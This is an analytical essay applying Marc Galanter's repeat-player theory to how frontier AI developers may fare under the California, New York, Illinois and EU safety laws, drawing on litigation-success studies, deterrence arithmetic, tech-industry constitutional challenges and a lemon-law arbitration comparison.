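# Repeat player advantage and the enforcement of rules on frontier AI developers

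## Repeat players and the laws that bind frontier AI developers

In the study of law and society, a repeat player is a party that takes part in similar legal disputes repeatedly and can plan for the long run, while a one-shotter uses the legal system rarely and cares mainly about the present case. The distinction comes from a 1974 article by the American legal scholar Marc Galanter, *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead*, which tried to explain why courts that apply the same rules to everyone can still favour some parties. The article became a classic, and Grossman, Macaulay and Kritzer (1999) counted more than 630 citations to it in a single index in their introduction to a symposium on it, *Do the "Haves" Still Come Out Ahead?*

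The companies that build the most capable AI models are now subject to safety laws in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union. They have money and lawyers, and they can expect to deal with the same enforcers for years. Research on repeat players therefore gives some grounds for predicting which parts of enforcement will be effective against them.

### Galanter's list of advantages

Galanter asked what kinds of parties come to court and how the differences among them affect results, whereas most accounts of the legal system start with the rules and trace their effects on the parties. His repeat player, as an ideal type, has litigated before and expects to do so again, has little at stake in any one case relative to its size, and has the resources to pursue its long-run interests. Insurance companies, prosecutors and finance companies come close. The one-shotter's claim is either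 very large for that person, as with an injury victim or a criminal defendant, or so small that enforcing it would cost more than it could bring in, as with a shopper sold underweight goods. Real parties fall on a continuum between these two types.

Galanter then listed nine advantages of repeat players. Experience gives them the foresight to arrange the next transaction and build a record in advance, and they write the form contract that the other side signs. They have specialists at hand and spread the cost over many cases. They also develop informal ties with officials, which Galanter illustrated with an earlier study of wage garnishment. In that study, a court clerk scheduled cases to suit the heaviest users and came to know them well. The clerk then listened more readily to the creditor's version of a dispute, because the creditor was an acquaintance and the debtor was a stranger.

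A repeat player also has a bargaining reputation to protect, which makes its threats believable. It can also risk an occasional bad loss to do better overall. An insurer can do this across hundreds of claims, while an accident victim with one claim will tend to accept a lower settlement to avoid the worst outcome.

Two of the advantages concern playing for rules, meaning that a party spends money now to get better rules later. The obvious way is lobbying. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reported that California's law came out weaker after the technology industry lobbied. A less visible way is litigation, where a repeat player can settle the cases it expects to lose and take to judgment the ones likely to produce a favourable precedent. Galanter drew on research into disputes between car manufacturers and their dealers, where a manufacturer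 might sensibly spend $40,000 of lawyers' time on a case that it could have settled for $10,000. The manufacturer wanted an interpretation of the statute that would guide its conduct in later cases, while the dealer wanted money. If many parties behave this way, the decided cases will favour repeat players even when every judge is impartial.

The last two advantages concern what happens once a rule exists. An experienced party can better tell which rules will change daily practice and which will remain symbolic, so it can concede symbolic defeats and save its effort for the changes that matter. It can also pay for the follow-up that turns a favourable rule into practice.

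Galanter called his essay speculative, and he qualified it in ways that later summaries often omit. He noted that legal tradition and judges' own preferences also shape doctrine. A one-shotter sometimes has an advantage, because someone who expects no further dealings can fight without fear of reprisal. Large organisations also act through employees whose interests may differ from the organisation's. Insurers, for example, sometimes took large claims to trial when settling would have served the company better, because a big settlement could damage the career of whoever approved it. Galanter wrote mainly about litigation, but he thought a similar analysis might apply to regulation and rule-making.

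### Repeat players, rich parties and governments

Wealth and repeat play often go together, but they are different things. A homeless alcoholic whom the police arrest every few weeks deals with the courts more often than most companies do, but cannot use the experience. A millionaire on trial for a single crime is still a one-shotter. Grossman and colleagues rejected the common reading of the article as a claim that the powerful always win. The advantage comes from a party's position, and a poor claimant can gain much of it through a specialist lawyer or an organisation that handles many similar cases.

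The term "repeat player" needs care when applied to frontier AI developers because their usual opponent is a government. Only the Attorney General can sue for penalties under California's law, and the New York and Illinois laws give private persons no right to sue. An injured individual would have to sue under other law. Galanter's chart of litigation classifies disputes between a regulatory agency and the firms it regulates as having repeat players on both sides.

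He expected little litigation in that box. Parties who deal with each other constantly have reasons to settle privately, since either can stop doing business with the other. But he called government a special kind of repeat player, because a company cannot switch state authorities as it could switch suppliers. Private pressure therefore counts for less, and both sides go to court more often. Regulated firms can still threaten political opposition, and they build informal relations with the agency's staff.

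Governments can also litigate very effectively for the long term. The Solicitor General, who represents the United States in the Supreme Court, allowed appeals in about one in ten of the cases that the government had lost and could appeal, while the government's opponents appealed nearly half of theirs. Grossman and colleagues added that governments also make the policies that shape litigation, so they may not fit the category of repeat player at all.

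An attorney general suing a frontier developer would thus bring experience, credibility and a practice of choosing which cases to bring. But the office would be working with a new statute, few or no precedents, and a technology that the defendant built. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report on California's law that the Carnegie Endowment first published, starts from the premise that frontier companies hold much of the relevant technical expertise. The company would therefore start out knowing more about the facts than the state, whatever the state's record in other fields.

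### Who the laws cover

The three state laws use nearly the same definitions. A frontier developer is a company that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting both the original training run and later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the definition excludes companies that only use or host other firms' models or build applications on them. A press release from the Illinois Senate Democrats, *Edly-Allen’s landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*, gives ChatGPT and Claude as examples of the models the law is meant to cover.

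Under *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, on the site Public.Law, California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update these definitions. Each review gives the companies another chance to argue about who should bear the duties.

Large frontier developers have the heaviest duties. Each must write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework, a document describing how it manages catastrophic risk. The state laws define that risk as a foreseeable and material chance that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Only certain kinds of incident count, such as those in which a model helps with a biological weapon. Large developers must also report critical safety incidents and publish summaries of their risk assessments when they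 release a model. The EU AI Act uses a different category, providers of general-purpose AI models, and adds duties for models that carry systemic risk.

### Four laws compared

The penalty clause of California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) is *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, also on Public.Law. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act took its present form in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which the governor signed in March 2026. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) became law in July 2026 despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state regulation of AI developers, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) recount in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. The law firm Wilson Sonsini set out the EU AI Act's enforcement terms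 in an August 2026 alert.

| Law | Who enforces | Maximum penalty | Start date | Outside audit required? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Attorney General | $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 | No |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Attorney General; an office in the Department of Financial Services receives reports and can fine companies that fail to register | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one; $1,000 a day for failure to register | 1 January 2027 | No |
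| SB 315 (Illinois) | Attorney General; the state emergency management agency receives reports and can fine companies that fail to register | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one; $1,000 a day for failure to register | 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 | Yes, every year |
| EU AI Act (general-purpose models) | European Commission, through its AI Office | €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher | Duties from 2 August 2025 and enforcement from 2 August 2026; most older models have until 2 August 2027 | No |

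The state penalties are similar partly by design. New York's legislature first set its penalties at $10 million and $30 million, then cut them to $1 million and $3 million in the amendment that aligned the RAISE Act with California's law, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Europe's maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher, so it grows with the company once turnover passes €500 million.

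### From rule to changed conduct

A safety law works only if it requires something of a company, someone detects a breach, an agency acts on it, and the sanction changes the company's conduct. Repeat players can gain an advantage at each of these steps, in different ways.

The state laws let companies write some of the requirements they must meet. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires a large frontier developer to comply with a framework describing its own approach to risk. This resembles the form contract in Galanter's list, where the experienced party drafts the terms. In all three states, a company that breaks its own framework violates the law, so promising more exposes it to more penalties. This gives companies an incentive to promise less and to word their promises vaguely, since vague promises are harder to break.

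Requirements written by the legislature itself can also fail to cover the conduct they were meant to address, and a vigilant agency cannot fix this through enforcement. In New York and Illinois, theft of a model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work) counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. The gap in California's SB 53 became apparent within a year, when Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the law did not cover a hack involving OpenAI.

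Regulators depend heavily on companies' own disclosures to detect violations. Companies write the incident reports and the summaries of risk from internal use, and they may redact published documents to protect trade secrets or security. Incident reports in New York and Illinois are exempt from freedom-of-information requests, so journalists and researchers cannot easily check them. Employees can also report violations, and the California and Illinois frontier laws protect whistleblowers. Morrison Foerster points out that New York's RAISE Act does not. Of the three states, only Illinois also requires a yearly outside audit. The EU's AI Office can investigate more directly by requesting documents and obtaining access to a model for its own evaluation, and a company that refuses risks a fine for the refusal itself.

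Agency action is the main bottleneck in the American laws, because only the Attorney General can sue for the main penalties. In New York, the office that receives the reports is in a different department and is required only to consider passing them on to the Attorney General. The New York and Illinois laws also allow a company that made a false statement about its risks the defence that it acted reasonably and in good faith. In Europe, the AI Office both gathers the information and imposes the fines, but it prefers to begin with what it calls "technical compliance dialogues". These talks may fix problems quickly, but informal ties also count most in them, and a large developer will have more of those ties than a small one.

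Whether a company changes its conduct depends largely on how large the sanction is compared with what the company gains from the breach, and this comparison can be quantified.

### When a breach pays

In the standard economic account of deterrence, a company compares the gain from breaking a rule with the expected penalty, which is the chance of being caught and sanctioned multiplied by the size of the sanction. Write G for the gain, p for the chance and F for the penalty. Breach pays when

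G > p × F

The chance p combines two of the steps above. If regulators detect half of all breaches and act on a fifth of those they detect, p is 0.5 × 0.2, or 10%.

A developer with $30 billion in yearly revenue and a 10% chance of sanction would face an expected penalty of at most $100,000 under a $1 million cap, or about two minutes of revenue. If the cap were 3% of yearly revenue, the largest fine would be $900 million and the expected penalty would be up to $90 million, which is 900 times as much and a little more than a day's revenue.

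The gap matters most when the gain from a violation exceeds the cap on the penalty. Suppose a company saves $5 million by skipping testing that its framework promises. With a $1 million penalty, the company comes out ahead even if the Attorney General is certain to find out and win, so better detection alone could not deter it. With a possible fine of $900 million, about a one in 180 chance of being fined that amount is enough to wipe out the expected gain.

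These are maximums, and actual penalties may be much lower. All three states tie the amount to the severity of the violation, and no one can yet know how close to 3% the AI Office will go. But even a European fine at one-hundredth of the maximum would be $9 million, with an expected cost of $900,000, nine times the highest expected cost of one violation in California.

California's penalty clause also sets its limit per violation without explaining how to count violations. If a company ignored its framework for a year, a court might find one violation or hundreds. Reaching the European ceiling in this example would take 900 violations in California, or 301 in New York. The first ruling on how to count them will matter far more to the industry than the penalty in that case. A developer would therefore have good reason to choose that case carefully and to settle any earlier one with unfavorable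 facts.

The formula leaves out consequences unrelated to the size of the fine. The AI Office can order corrective measures and, in serious cases, ask a provider to withdraw a model from the market, which could cost more than any fine. The New York and Illinois laws leave other legal duties in place, so a finding of false statements could encourage suits under other statutes, and customers may leave. Employees who would have to sign a misleading report face personal risks and, like Galanter's insurance staff, may fear consequences the company could afford. A $1 million penalty can therefore deter more than its size suggests, especially when a court publicly finds that a company misled the public about safety.

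Low caps also help make a developer a repeat player, which by definition has little at stake in each case and so can accept losing some and fight others for the precedent. A $1 million limit puts a $30 billion company in that position every time. A possible loss of $900 million would not, and it would give the company much stronger reasons to comply or settle early. But the company would also have reason to spend heavily on contesting the fine, for years if necessary, which could discourage the regulator from trying to impose it. A higher F may therefore bring a lower p. In this example, though, p would have to drop from 10% to about one in 9,000 before the European ceiling deterred as little as the Californian one.

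## Who wins in court: studies of litigants' success

Whether a developer gains by breaking a rule depends partly on whether the state would win if it sued. Galanter gave reasons to expect experienced parties with money to win more often, but he did not count results. Other researchers have since counted them, mainly in appeal courts, where published opinions record who the parties were and who won. In most of these courts, governments win most often and individuals least often, with businesses in between. The gaps vary greatly from court to court, and researchers still disagree about whether experience, money or something else causes them.

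### The net advantage measure

Appeal courts usually uphold the decision they review, so a party that mostly defends appeals will win most of its cases without any special skill. Wheeler, Cartwright and colleagues (1987), in *Do the "Haves" Come Out Ahead?*, corrected for this by using net advantage, the rate at which a party wins the appeals it brings minus the rate at which it loses the appeals others bring against it.

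A party that wins 40% of its own appeals and loses 25% of those brought against it has a net advantage of +15. Suppose it takes part in 100 appeals. If it brings 20 and defends 80, it wins 8 and 60, for a total of 68. If it brings 80 and defends 20, it wins 32 and 15, for a total of 47. Its raw win rate is 21 points lower in the second case, although it is just as successful in each role, and its net advantage is still +15.

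When a study covers only cases between two kinds of party, the two sides' scores are equal in size but opposite in sign. If state governments win 45% of their appeals against companies, and companies win 35% of their appeals against state governments, the states score +10 and the companies −10.

The measure does not correct for how parties choose their cases. A party that appeals only when its case is strong will score well even if the judges favor neither side.

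### State supreme courts, 1870 to 1970

Wheeler and colleagues sampled 5,904 cases from the supreme courts of 16 American states, taking 18 opinions at random from each court for every fifth year between 1870 and 1970. Law students read each opinion and recorded the parties, the area of law and the result. Opinions rarely reveal how rich the parties are, so the researchers sorted them into classes, assuming that organisations are usually stronger than individuals and that large governments are usually stronger than businesses.

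City and state governments scored +11.8, business organisations +3.1, individuals −1.5, small-town governments −1.6 and sole proprietors −5.4. In cases between unequal parties, the stronger side won 42.0% of its appeals and the weaker side 36.8%, a difference of about five points. Business organisations had an edge of only 1.8 points over individuals. The authors called the advantage "rather small".

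The stronger party's net advantage was larger where that party could be identified more reliably. It averaged 9.3 points in disputes between landlords and tenants, creditors and debtors, or employers and workers. Workplace accident cases suggest that a change in the law can shrink the gap. Employers had a 12.7-point advantage when injured workers had to bring ordinary injury suits, but only a 2.4-point advantage under the workers' compensation schemes that replaced those suits. The old rules were widely thought to favour employers, and the new ones were meant to restore the balance.

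The study also made a rough comparison of lawyers by separating law firms from solo lawyers. Where the gap in strength between the parties was moderate, weaker parties won 47.8% of their appeals when they had a firm and the other side had a solo lawyer. With the lawyers reversed, they won 29.1%. But stronger parties kept an advantage of 5.4 points when both sides had firms, so the type of lawyer did not explain all of it.

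Wheeler and colleagues doubted that judges simply favoured business or government, because small businesses would then have done well too, yet larger businesses beat them by 16.3 points. They concluded that the stronger parties were probably better at litigation, including choosing which cases to fight, but their best statistical models left about 80% of the variation in results unexplained. Farole (1999), in *Reexamining Litigant Success in State Supreme Courts*, later repeated the study with newer data from five states and again found governments ahead.

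### Federal appeals courts, 1925 to 1988

The gaps were much wider in the federal courts. Songer, Sheehan and Haire's *Do the "Haves" Come Out Ahead over Time?* (1999) draws on a random sample of published decisions from every federal circuit for each year from 1925 to 1988. The federal government won 51.3% of its appeals and lost 25.7% of those against it, a net advantage of +25.6 percentage points. The net advantage was +15.6 for state and local governments, −2.8 for businesses and −12.6 for individuals.

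The table gives the head-to-head results from both studies, in points of net advantage for the party named first.

| Match-up | State supreme courts, 1870–1970 | Federal appeals courts, 1925–1988 |
|---|---|---|
| Business against individual | +1.8 | +6.3 |
| State or city government against individual | +8.4 | +19.5 |
| State or city government against business | +6.9 | +21.2 |
| Federal government against individual | – | +34.5 |
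| Federal government against business | – | +21.9 |

The categories do not match exactly. The state court figures for businesses leave out sole proprietors, and the federal court figures for state governments include all local governments.

The pattern held through large political changes. Songer and colleagues divided the 64 years into five periods, which included the New Deal and the liberal 1960s. The presumed stronger party came out ahead in every match-up they could measure except one, in 1961 to 1969, when individuals beat businesses by 6.4 points.

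Part of the governments' lead comes from criminal cases, because convicted defendants often appeal even when they have little chance of winning. The federal government's margin over individuals was 26.7 points in civil cases and 43.2 in criminal cases. For state and local governments, it was 11.1 points in civil cases and 34.3 in criminal cases. A suit against an AI developer would be civil, so the civil figures are the better guide.

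Songer and colleagues ran a regression that controlled for whether the case was criminal and for the party of the president who appointed each judge. They ranked appellants from individual to business to state government to federal government, and each step up raised the odds of winning by about 39%. The odds were also about 61% higher when the panel's political majority leaned towards the appellant's side.

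### Courts where the pattern breaks down

The US Supreme Court is the main American exception. *Ideology, Status, and the Differential Success of Direct Parties* (Sheehan, Mishler and Songer, 1992) compared ten categories of litigant there and found that those with more resources or experience did not consistently do better. Success depended more on whether the justices were liberal or conservative. In the study's figures for 1953 to 1988, which Songer and colleagues reproduce, the federal government scored +35.9 but big business scored −19.3, worse than individuals.

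Newer data also suggest that the justices' politics matter. *The Supreme Court's Pro-Wealthy Bias Is Growing* (2026), from the progressive think tank Roosevelt Forward, classified 1,782 Supreme Court cases by whether the decision moved resources towards richer or poorer parties. The share of votes for the wealthy side has split increasingly along party lines. The study measures which side benefited economically, not whether a party had litigated before, so it does not test Galanter's theory directly. But it suggests that a large company's prospects in the Supreme Court depend heavily on who the justices are.

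Songer and colleagues explained the difference by workload. Federal appeals courts must take every appeal within their jurisdiction. Their judges have many routine cases and little time, so they rely on the parties to frame the issues, which helps a well-prepared party. The Supreme Court chooses a small number of hard cases in which the law is unsettled and the justices' own views count for more.

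Outside the United States, the results are similar but less uniform. In the largest comparison, *Does Privilege Prevail?*, Haynie, Randazzo and Sheehan analysed more than 15,000 decisions from 1970 to 2000 by the highest courts of Australia, Canada, India, the Philippines, South Africa and the United Kingdom. In an interview for UVA Press' *Authors' Corner*, they reported that national governments had a substantial advantage, that individuals were often at a significant disadvantage, and that businesses significantly increased their chances by spending more on a case. The results also varied with the type of law and with each country's politics and economy. One earlier study of the Philippines, which Songer and colleagues summarise, found that individuals did better than either governments or businesses. Its explanation was that courts in developing countries may support redistribution to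 strengthen their own legitimacy.

### Why governments win most

In *The Government Gorilla*, the political scientist Herbert Kritzer (2003) argued that governments' success in court is weaker evidence about repeat players in general than earlier studies had assumed. A company can lobby for a better rule or litigate until it gets one, but a government passes the statutes and sets much of the procedure, and its own judges apply them.

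The federal government has other advantages in litigation. Songer and colleagues noted that judges reviewing federal agencies' decisions have traditionally deferred to the agencies' expertise. They also estimated that since 1946 the government has taken part in more than half of all published federal appeals decisions, which gives it unmatched experience.

Szmer, Songer and Bowie (2016), in *Party Capability and the U.S. Courts of Appeals*, tested how much of stronger parties' advantage in court is due to the federal government. They used federal appeals from 1997 to 2002 and interviewed more than 60 appeals judges. The government accounted for a good part of the advantage but not all of it, since other stronger parties also had an advantage, though a smaller one.

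Their study also gave the first systematic evidence that stronger parties hire better lawyers. It combined the arguing lawyer's experience, the prestige of that lawyer's law school and the size of the legal team into one index. Stronger clients had teams that scored higher on the index, and parties whose teams outscored their opponents' won more votes from judges, even after the researchers controlled for the type of party.

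Federal government lawyers stood out for their experience, having worked on an average of 56.6 earlier federal appeals (median 19). Lawyers for multinational companies averaged 10.6 (median 5), though more than a tenth of them had more experience than the median government lawyer. The companies' lawyers had more often attended elite law schools. Several judges trusted government lawyers more, and one said that they would often point out the arguments on both sides of an issue. Another judge expected "a different result" if the researchers looked only at cases between the government and major corporations.

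The frontier AI laws target some of the richest companies in the world, but the +21.2 that state and local governments scored against businesses in the federal courts is an average over firms of all sizes. Studies that isolate the largest firms differ on how far governments lead them. When Wheeler and colleagues looked only at railroads, banks, manufacturers and insurers, these companies had a 1.4-point advantage over governments, effectively a tie. That result rests on 109 cases, and many of the companies were small by modern standards. Songer and colleagues reproduce figures for Canada's Supreme Court in which the federal government had a net advantage of +20.4, big business +15.0 and provincial governments only +3.7. In their figures for three American federal circuits in 1986, the federal government scored +45.1, state and city governments +29.9 and big business +5.9. The federal government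 was also far ahead of big business in the US Supreme Court. The Canadian, circuit and US Supreme Court scores cover all of a party's opponents, so they do not show how large companies fared against governments directly.

Some of the government's usual advantages in court would count for less in a suit over frontier AI. An attorney general who sues under California's SB 53 asks the court to make the first finding of a violation, so the judge has no agency decision to defer to. The state wrote the statute, which fits Kritzer's argument, but the company wrote the framework it is accused of breaking. And the judges were praising the experience of federal lawyers in federal courts. A state may still have an advantage over a large developer, but probably a smaller one than the averages for all businesses suggest.

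### Experience, money or the choice of cases

All of these studies infer experience from the type of party, but governments and large companies have more money and power as well as more experience, so the effects are hard to separate. Lempert (1999), in *A Classic at 25*, a comment on the symposium that included the Songer and Farole studies, argued that no one had shown that repeat playing itself matters much. Showing this would require comparing powerful parties that litigate often with equally powerful parties that do not, which the American studies had not done. The one symposium paper that measured how often enterprises went to court, a study of Russian companies, found no consistent effect of experience, though it looked at how they handled disputes and not at whether they won.

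Songer and colleagues had tried to determine from their own data whether money or skill in choosing cases matters more. They reasoned that money should help a party equally whether it brings an appeal or defends one, but only the party that lost in the lower court can decide whether to appeal. A greater effect of status among appellants than among respondents would therefore suggest that skill in choosing cases matters more. In their regression, the coefficient for the appellant's status was about three times as large as the one for the respondent's.

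Lempert accepted that the result was consistent with their view but offered a simpler explanation, lawyers' pay and workload. A private lawyer usually earns a fee from an appeal even if it fails. A government lawyer earns the same salary whether or not the office appeals, and a string of losses may harm a career. Government offices also have more cases than they can pursue, so they drop the weak ones. They would then win more of their appeals even if they had no plan to shape the law. Lempert also noted that business appellants won only slightly more often than individuals, 30.8% against 26.1%. If experience were decisive, businesses should have done better. A check by Songer and colleagues supports the doubt about categories. Of 50 businesses they sampled from 1988, only 24 had appeared in those courts in the previous five years.

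This objection has more force for companies than for governments. A government office that drops weak cases for lack of time ends up with much the same record as one that drops them to build precedent. The first frontier developers sued under the new laws, however, will have an advantage over the state from the start if money matters most, but little advantage if experience does, because no one has litigated those laws before. Lempert thought wealth and power mattered more, and the findings on lawyers and business spending fit that view better than the view that experience alone explains the advantage.

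Case selection is another problem, because most disputes end before any judge rules on the merits, and the rest are not typical. Eisenberg and Farber, in *The Litigious Plaintiff Hypothesis*, traced this to the decision to sue. Using data on more than 200,000 federal civil cases, they found that suits by individuals went to trial more often than other suits and that the plaintiffs won less often. A low win rate can therefore reflect who chooses to sue and to continue, as well as how courts treat them.

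Settlements can also hide the weaker party's successes. A company that expects to lose will often pay to settle, so these defeats never appear among the decided cases. Lempert concluded that the stronger side might lose most of its disputes and still win most of the published ones. Winning a judgment also doesn't guarantee payment. In small claims courts, organisations usually won their debt cases against individuals, but often collected only part of what the court awarded. When one researcher counted only the cases in which a business secured at least half of its claim, businesses no longer had a lead.

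Lempert expected wealthy parties to gain more from lobbying legislatures than from litigating for precedent. Win rates would not measure the gains from lobbying, because a company cannot lose a case about a duty that its industry has already persuaded a legislature to drop.

### Settling the weak cases and fighting the strong ones

Settlement also affects which rules courts make. In *The Rule of Law and the Litigation Process* (1999), Catherine Albiston analysed early judicial opinions interpreting the Family and Medical Leave Act of 1993, a US federal law that gives many employees unpaid leave for illness or family care. She argued that employers could settle the cases they were likely to lose and litigate those they were likely to win, as Galanter had described, so the published opinions came mostly from cases that favoured employers.

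The mechanism depends on summary judgment, in which a judge decides a case without a trial because the important facts are not in dispute. An employer that wins summary judgment usually ends the case, often with a written opinion that later judges can cite. An employer that loses the motion can still settle before trial, and few employees would refuse a good offer for a precedent that would help strangers.

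Suppose 100 employees bring claims. The employers settle the 60 strongest and litigate the other 40, of which they win 35. Employees have gained something in 65 of the 100 disputes. But a judge who consults the decided cases will find 35 wins for employers and 5 for employees, and may reasonably conclude that the act protects employees less than they think. Later employees and their lawyers will read the same cases and expect less. In the later book *Institutional Inequality and the Mobilization of the Family and Medical Leave Act*, Albiston connected this to the law's symbolic effect, which shrinks when courts do not hear the cases most likely to produce broad readings of the right.

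Lempert valued the mechanism but thought the evidence for its effects was incomplete. Albiston's data did not show whether the employers were frequent litigants under the act, or whether they moved for summary judgment as a strategy or as a routine step in any defence. Conservative judges might have explained some of the results. It was also unclear whether claims that succeeded in the early years later began to fail, as they would if precedent had really shifted.

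The same strategy would be harder to use against a state. Under SB 53 only the attorney general can sue, and he or she has reasons to want a precedent. The attorney general can also ask for an admission or continuing duties in return for agreeing to settle. But there may be only a few cases in the first years, so a single early ruling would carry more weight than any of the leave cases did. An attorney general with a limited budget might also accept a quick settlement that leaves the statute's meaning unresolved, which would suit a developer whose framework is vague.

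### Technology companies as plaintiffs

Companies in the United States can ask a federal court to block a state law before the state has applied it to anyone, rather than wait for an enforcer to choose a case. Technology companies do so regularly. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Google, Meta and Amazon, is close to Galanter's ideal repeat player. It brings similar cases in many states, spreads the cost across its members, and can choose which laws to challenge first.

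It relies mainly on the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech and also limits the government's power to force anyone to speak. In August 2024 the federal appeals court for California and neighbouring states kept in place an order blocking the part of California's Age-Appropriate Design Code that required online businesses to assess and report the risk that their services would expose children to harmful material. The court found that this requirement probably compelled companies to give opinions on sensitive subjects. A month later the same court sided with X, the social media company, against a California law requiring platforms to report how they moderate categories such as hate speech and extremism. California settled in February 2025 and agreed not to enforce those reporting duties, but the precedent remained.

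These rulings bear on frontier AI laws, which also require companies to assess risks and report on them. But a framework on biological weapons or loss of control differs from a report on lawful but offensive speech. Courts apply a more lenient test when a law requires a business to disclose factual, uncontroversial information about its product. California could argue that this test applies to SB 53, and a developer could answer that judgments about catastrophic risk are neither purely factual nor uncontroversial.

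NetChoice has also had setbacks. In July 2024 the Supreme Court set aside the appeal rulings on social media laws in Florida and Texas because the lower courts had not examined everything each law covered. The majority accepted that choosing and arranging posts can be protected expression, but the decision made it harder to strike down a whole law before anyone has enforced it. In August 2025 the Supreme Court let Mississippi enforce an age-verification law while NetChoice's case continued. The next month the appeals court that had ruled against California in 2024 upheld most of the state's limits on personalised feeds for minors.

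The challenge closest to the frontier AI laws came from xAI, the AI company Elon Musk founded. In December 2025 it sued over AB 2013, a California law that requires developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their training data. xAI argued that the law violates the Constitution because it takes trade secrets without the compensation the Fifth Amendment requires, compels speech, and is too vague to satisfy due process. In March 2026 a federal district judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued. The judge accepted that information about datasets could in principle be a trade secret, but found that xAI had not shown what was distinctive about its own datasets.

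A developer that challenged SB 53 on the same ground would face a further difficulty, because the law already lets companies redact trade secrets from what they publish. A company would also find it awkward to argue that its framework is vague, since it chose the wording.

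## Car warranty disputes in California and Vermont

A company that fails to block a law can still influence what counts as complying with it. Car manufacturers did this with state "lemon laws", which entitle the buyer of a defective new car to a refund or replacement if the manufacturer cannot fix it. They set up their own programmes to hear buyers' complaints, then persuaded legislators to write those programmes into the statutes. The frontier AI laws also rely on documents and procedures that companies design for themselves.

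### How company programmes became law

California passed the first consumer warranty law in the United States, the Song-Beverly Consumer Warranty Act, in 1970. *The Privatization of Public Legal Rights* (Talesh 2009) traces the law's history through about 4,000 pages of legislative records. Its sponsor, Senator Alfred Song, wanted to give consumers "legal weapons" for use in court. Once manufacturers saw that the bill would pass, they went through it with Song word by word. The final version cut the maximum civil penalty from three times the buyer's damages to two. It also made manufacturers liable only after "a reasonable number of attempts" at repair, which it did not define. Through the 1970s, manufacturers rarely admitted that they had had a reasonable number of attempts, and few buyers got their money back.

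In 1980 Assemblywoman Sally Tanner proposed that, after four failed repairs or 20 days in the workshop, the law should presume that the manufacturer had had its chance to fix the car. Ford, General Motors and Chrysler responded with reports praising the dispute programmes they had created since 1970 as quick, informal and good for customer satisfaction. In these programmes, panels of three to five people, often including company and dealer representatives, heard complaints. The bill failed in 1980. Tanner withdrew it in 1981, after a Senate subcommittee tied it to the manufacturers' programmes, because she did not want to send buyers to company-sponsored panels.

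The version that passed in 1982 still let buyers use the presumption in court only if they had first gone through the manufacturer's programme, where a qualifying one existed. Arbitrators in these programmes could order another repair, a remedy the statute did not offer, and could award penalties or lawyers' fees only if the programme's own rules allowed it. The arbitrator's decision bound the manufacturer but not the buyer. If the buyer rejected it and sued, the manufacturer could put the arbitrator's findings before the jury. The legislature never formally examined whether the programmes were fair.

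The state did not supervise the arbitration either. Buyers complained that arbitrators did not know the lemon law and that some panels would not hear buyers in person. When Tanner proposed state certification in 1987, General Motors objected that it would have to train its arbitrators in the law. It had about 1,000 arbitrators in California, and no more than 250 were lawyers. Under the resulting compromise, arbitrators had to "take into account" the statute but could choose which standards to apply.

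In 1991 the State Assembly voted 72–0 to bar buyers from suing until they had used a certified programme. Tanner had the proposal withdrawn just before the Senate's final vote, after consumer advocates protested. A law firm that represented car buyers had gathered figures to oppose it. In 1990 a programme that the Better Business Bureau ran for many manufacturers decided 600 refund claims. About 25% of the buyers received a refund and 57% another repair attempt. A manufacturer could report that 82% of buyers had won something, although only a quarter had won what they could have obtained in court. The firm had an interest in the outcome, but the figures came from a lawyer for the Bureau's national council.

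In four decisions from 1994 and 1995, California's courts held that a certified programme protected a manufacturer from penalties for breaches that were not wilful. Juries deciding whether a breach was wilful were to consider, among other things, whether the manufacturer had written policies for resolving disputes. A programme therefore counted in a manufacturer's favour even when it had not helped the buyer.

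Recent changes to California's law let manufacturers require mediation in qualifying lawsuits for a refund or replacement, according to *Rising Lemon Law Disputes, Reliable Resolution*, a page promoting the American Arbitration Association's mediation service. The lawyer Joseph Kaufman (2024) argued in *California's Lemon Law has been gutted* that the changes shifted the burden of defective cars from manufacturers to buyers.

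### The private programmes and Vermont's public board

Vermont's lemon law, passed in 1984, reflected a different bargain from California's. In *Institutional and Political Sources of Legislative Change*, Talesh attributes the difference to who took part. California's act had never made dealers liable, and no dealers appear in the legislative record of its lemon law. Vermont's first draft made dealers liable, so they lobbied hard against it. Of the 56 people who testified, 12 represented dealers, 19 were consumers or their advocates, and only 4 represented manufacturers. Consumers gave up the option of going to court, dealers escaped liability, and manufacturers accepted a state-run board. Buyers in Vermont can still choose a manufacturer's programme, but they overwhelmingly choose the board.

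California and Vermont gave car buyers similar rights on paper. For *How Dispute Resolution System Design Matters*, Talesh studied how the two states' systems worked by conducting 59 interviews and attending four training courses for California arbitrators. Vermont had no formal course.

| | California's private programmes | Vermont's Lemon Law Board |
|---|---|---|
| Who runs the hearing | A private organisation that manufacturers pay | The state |
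| Who decides | One arbitrator | Three citizens, a car dealer and a technical expert, all appointees of the governor |
| Who trains the arbitrators | The private organisation, in a course of two to three days with its own manual | A state administrator, briefly; members get the full statute |
| How arbitrators find facts | They rely on what the parties present | They question both sides |
| Possible awards | Refund, replacement, another repair or expenses | Refund or replacement |
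| Court afterwards | The buyer can reject the decision and sue | Only a narrow appeal |
| Buyers who won a refund or replacement, 1996–2007 | 30% | 59% |

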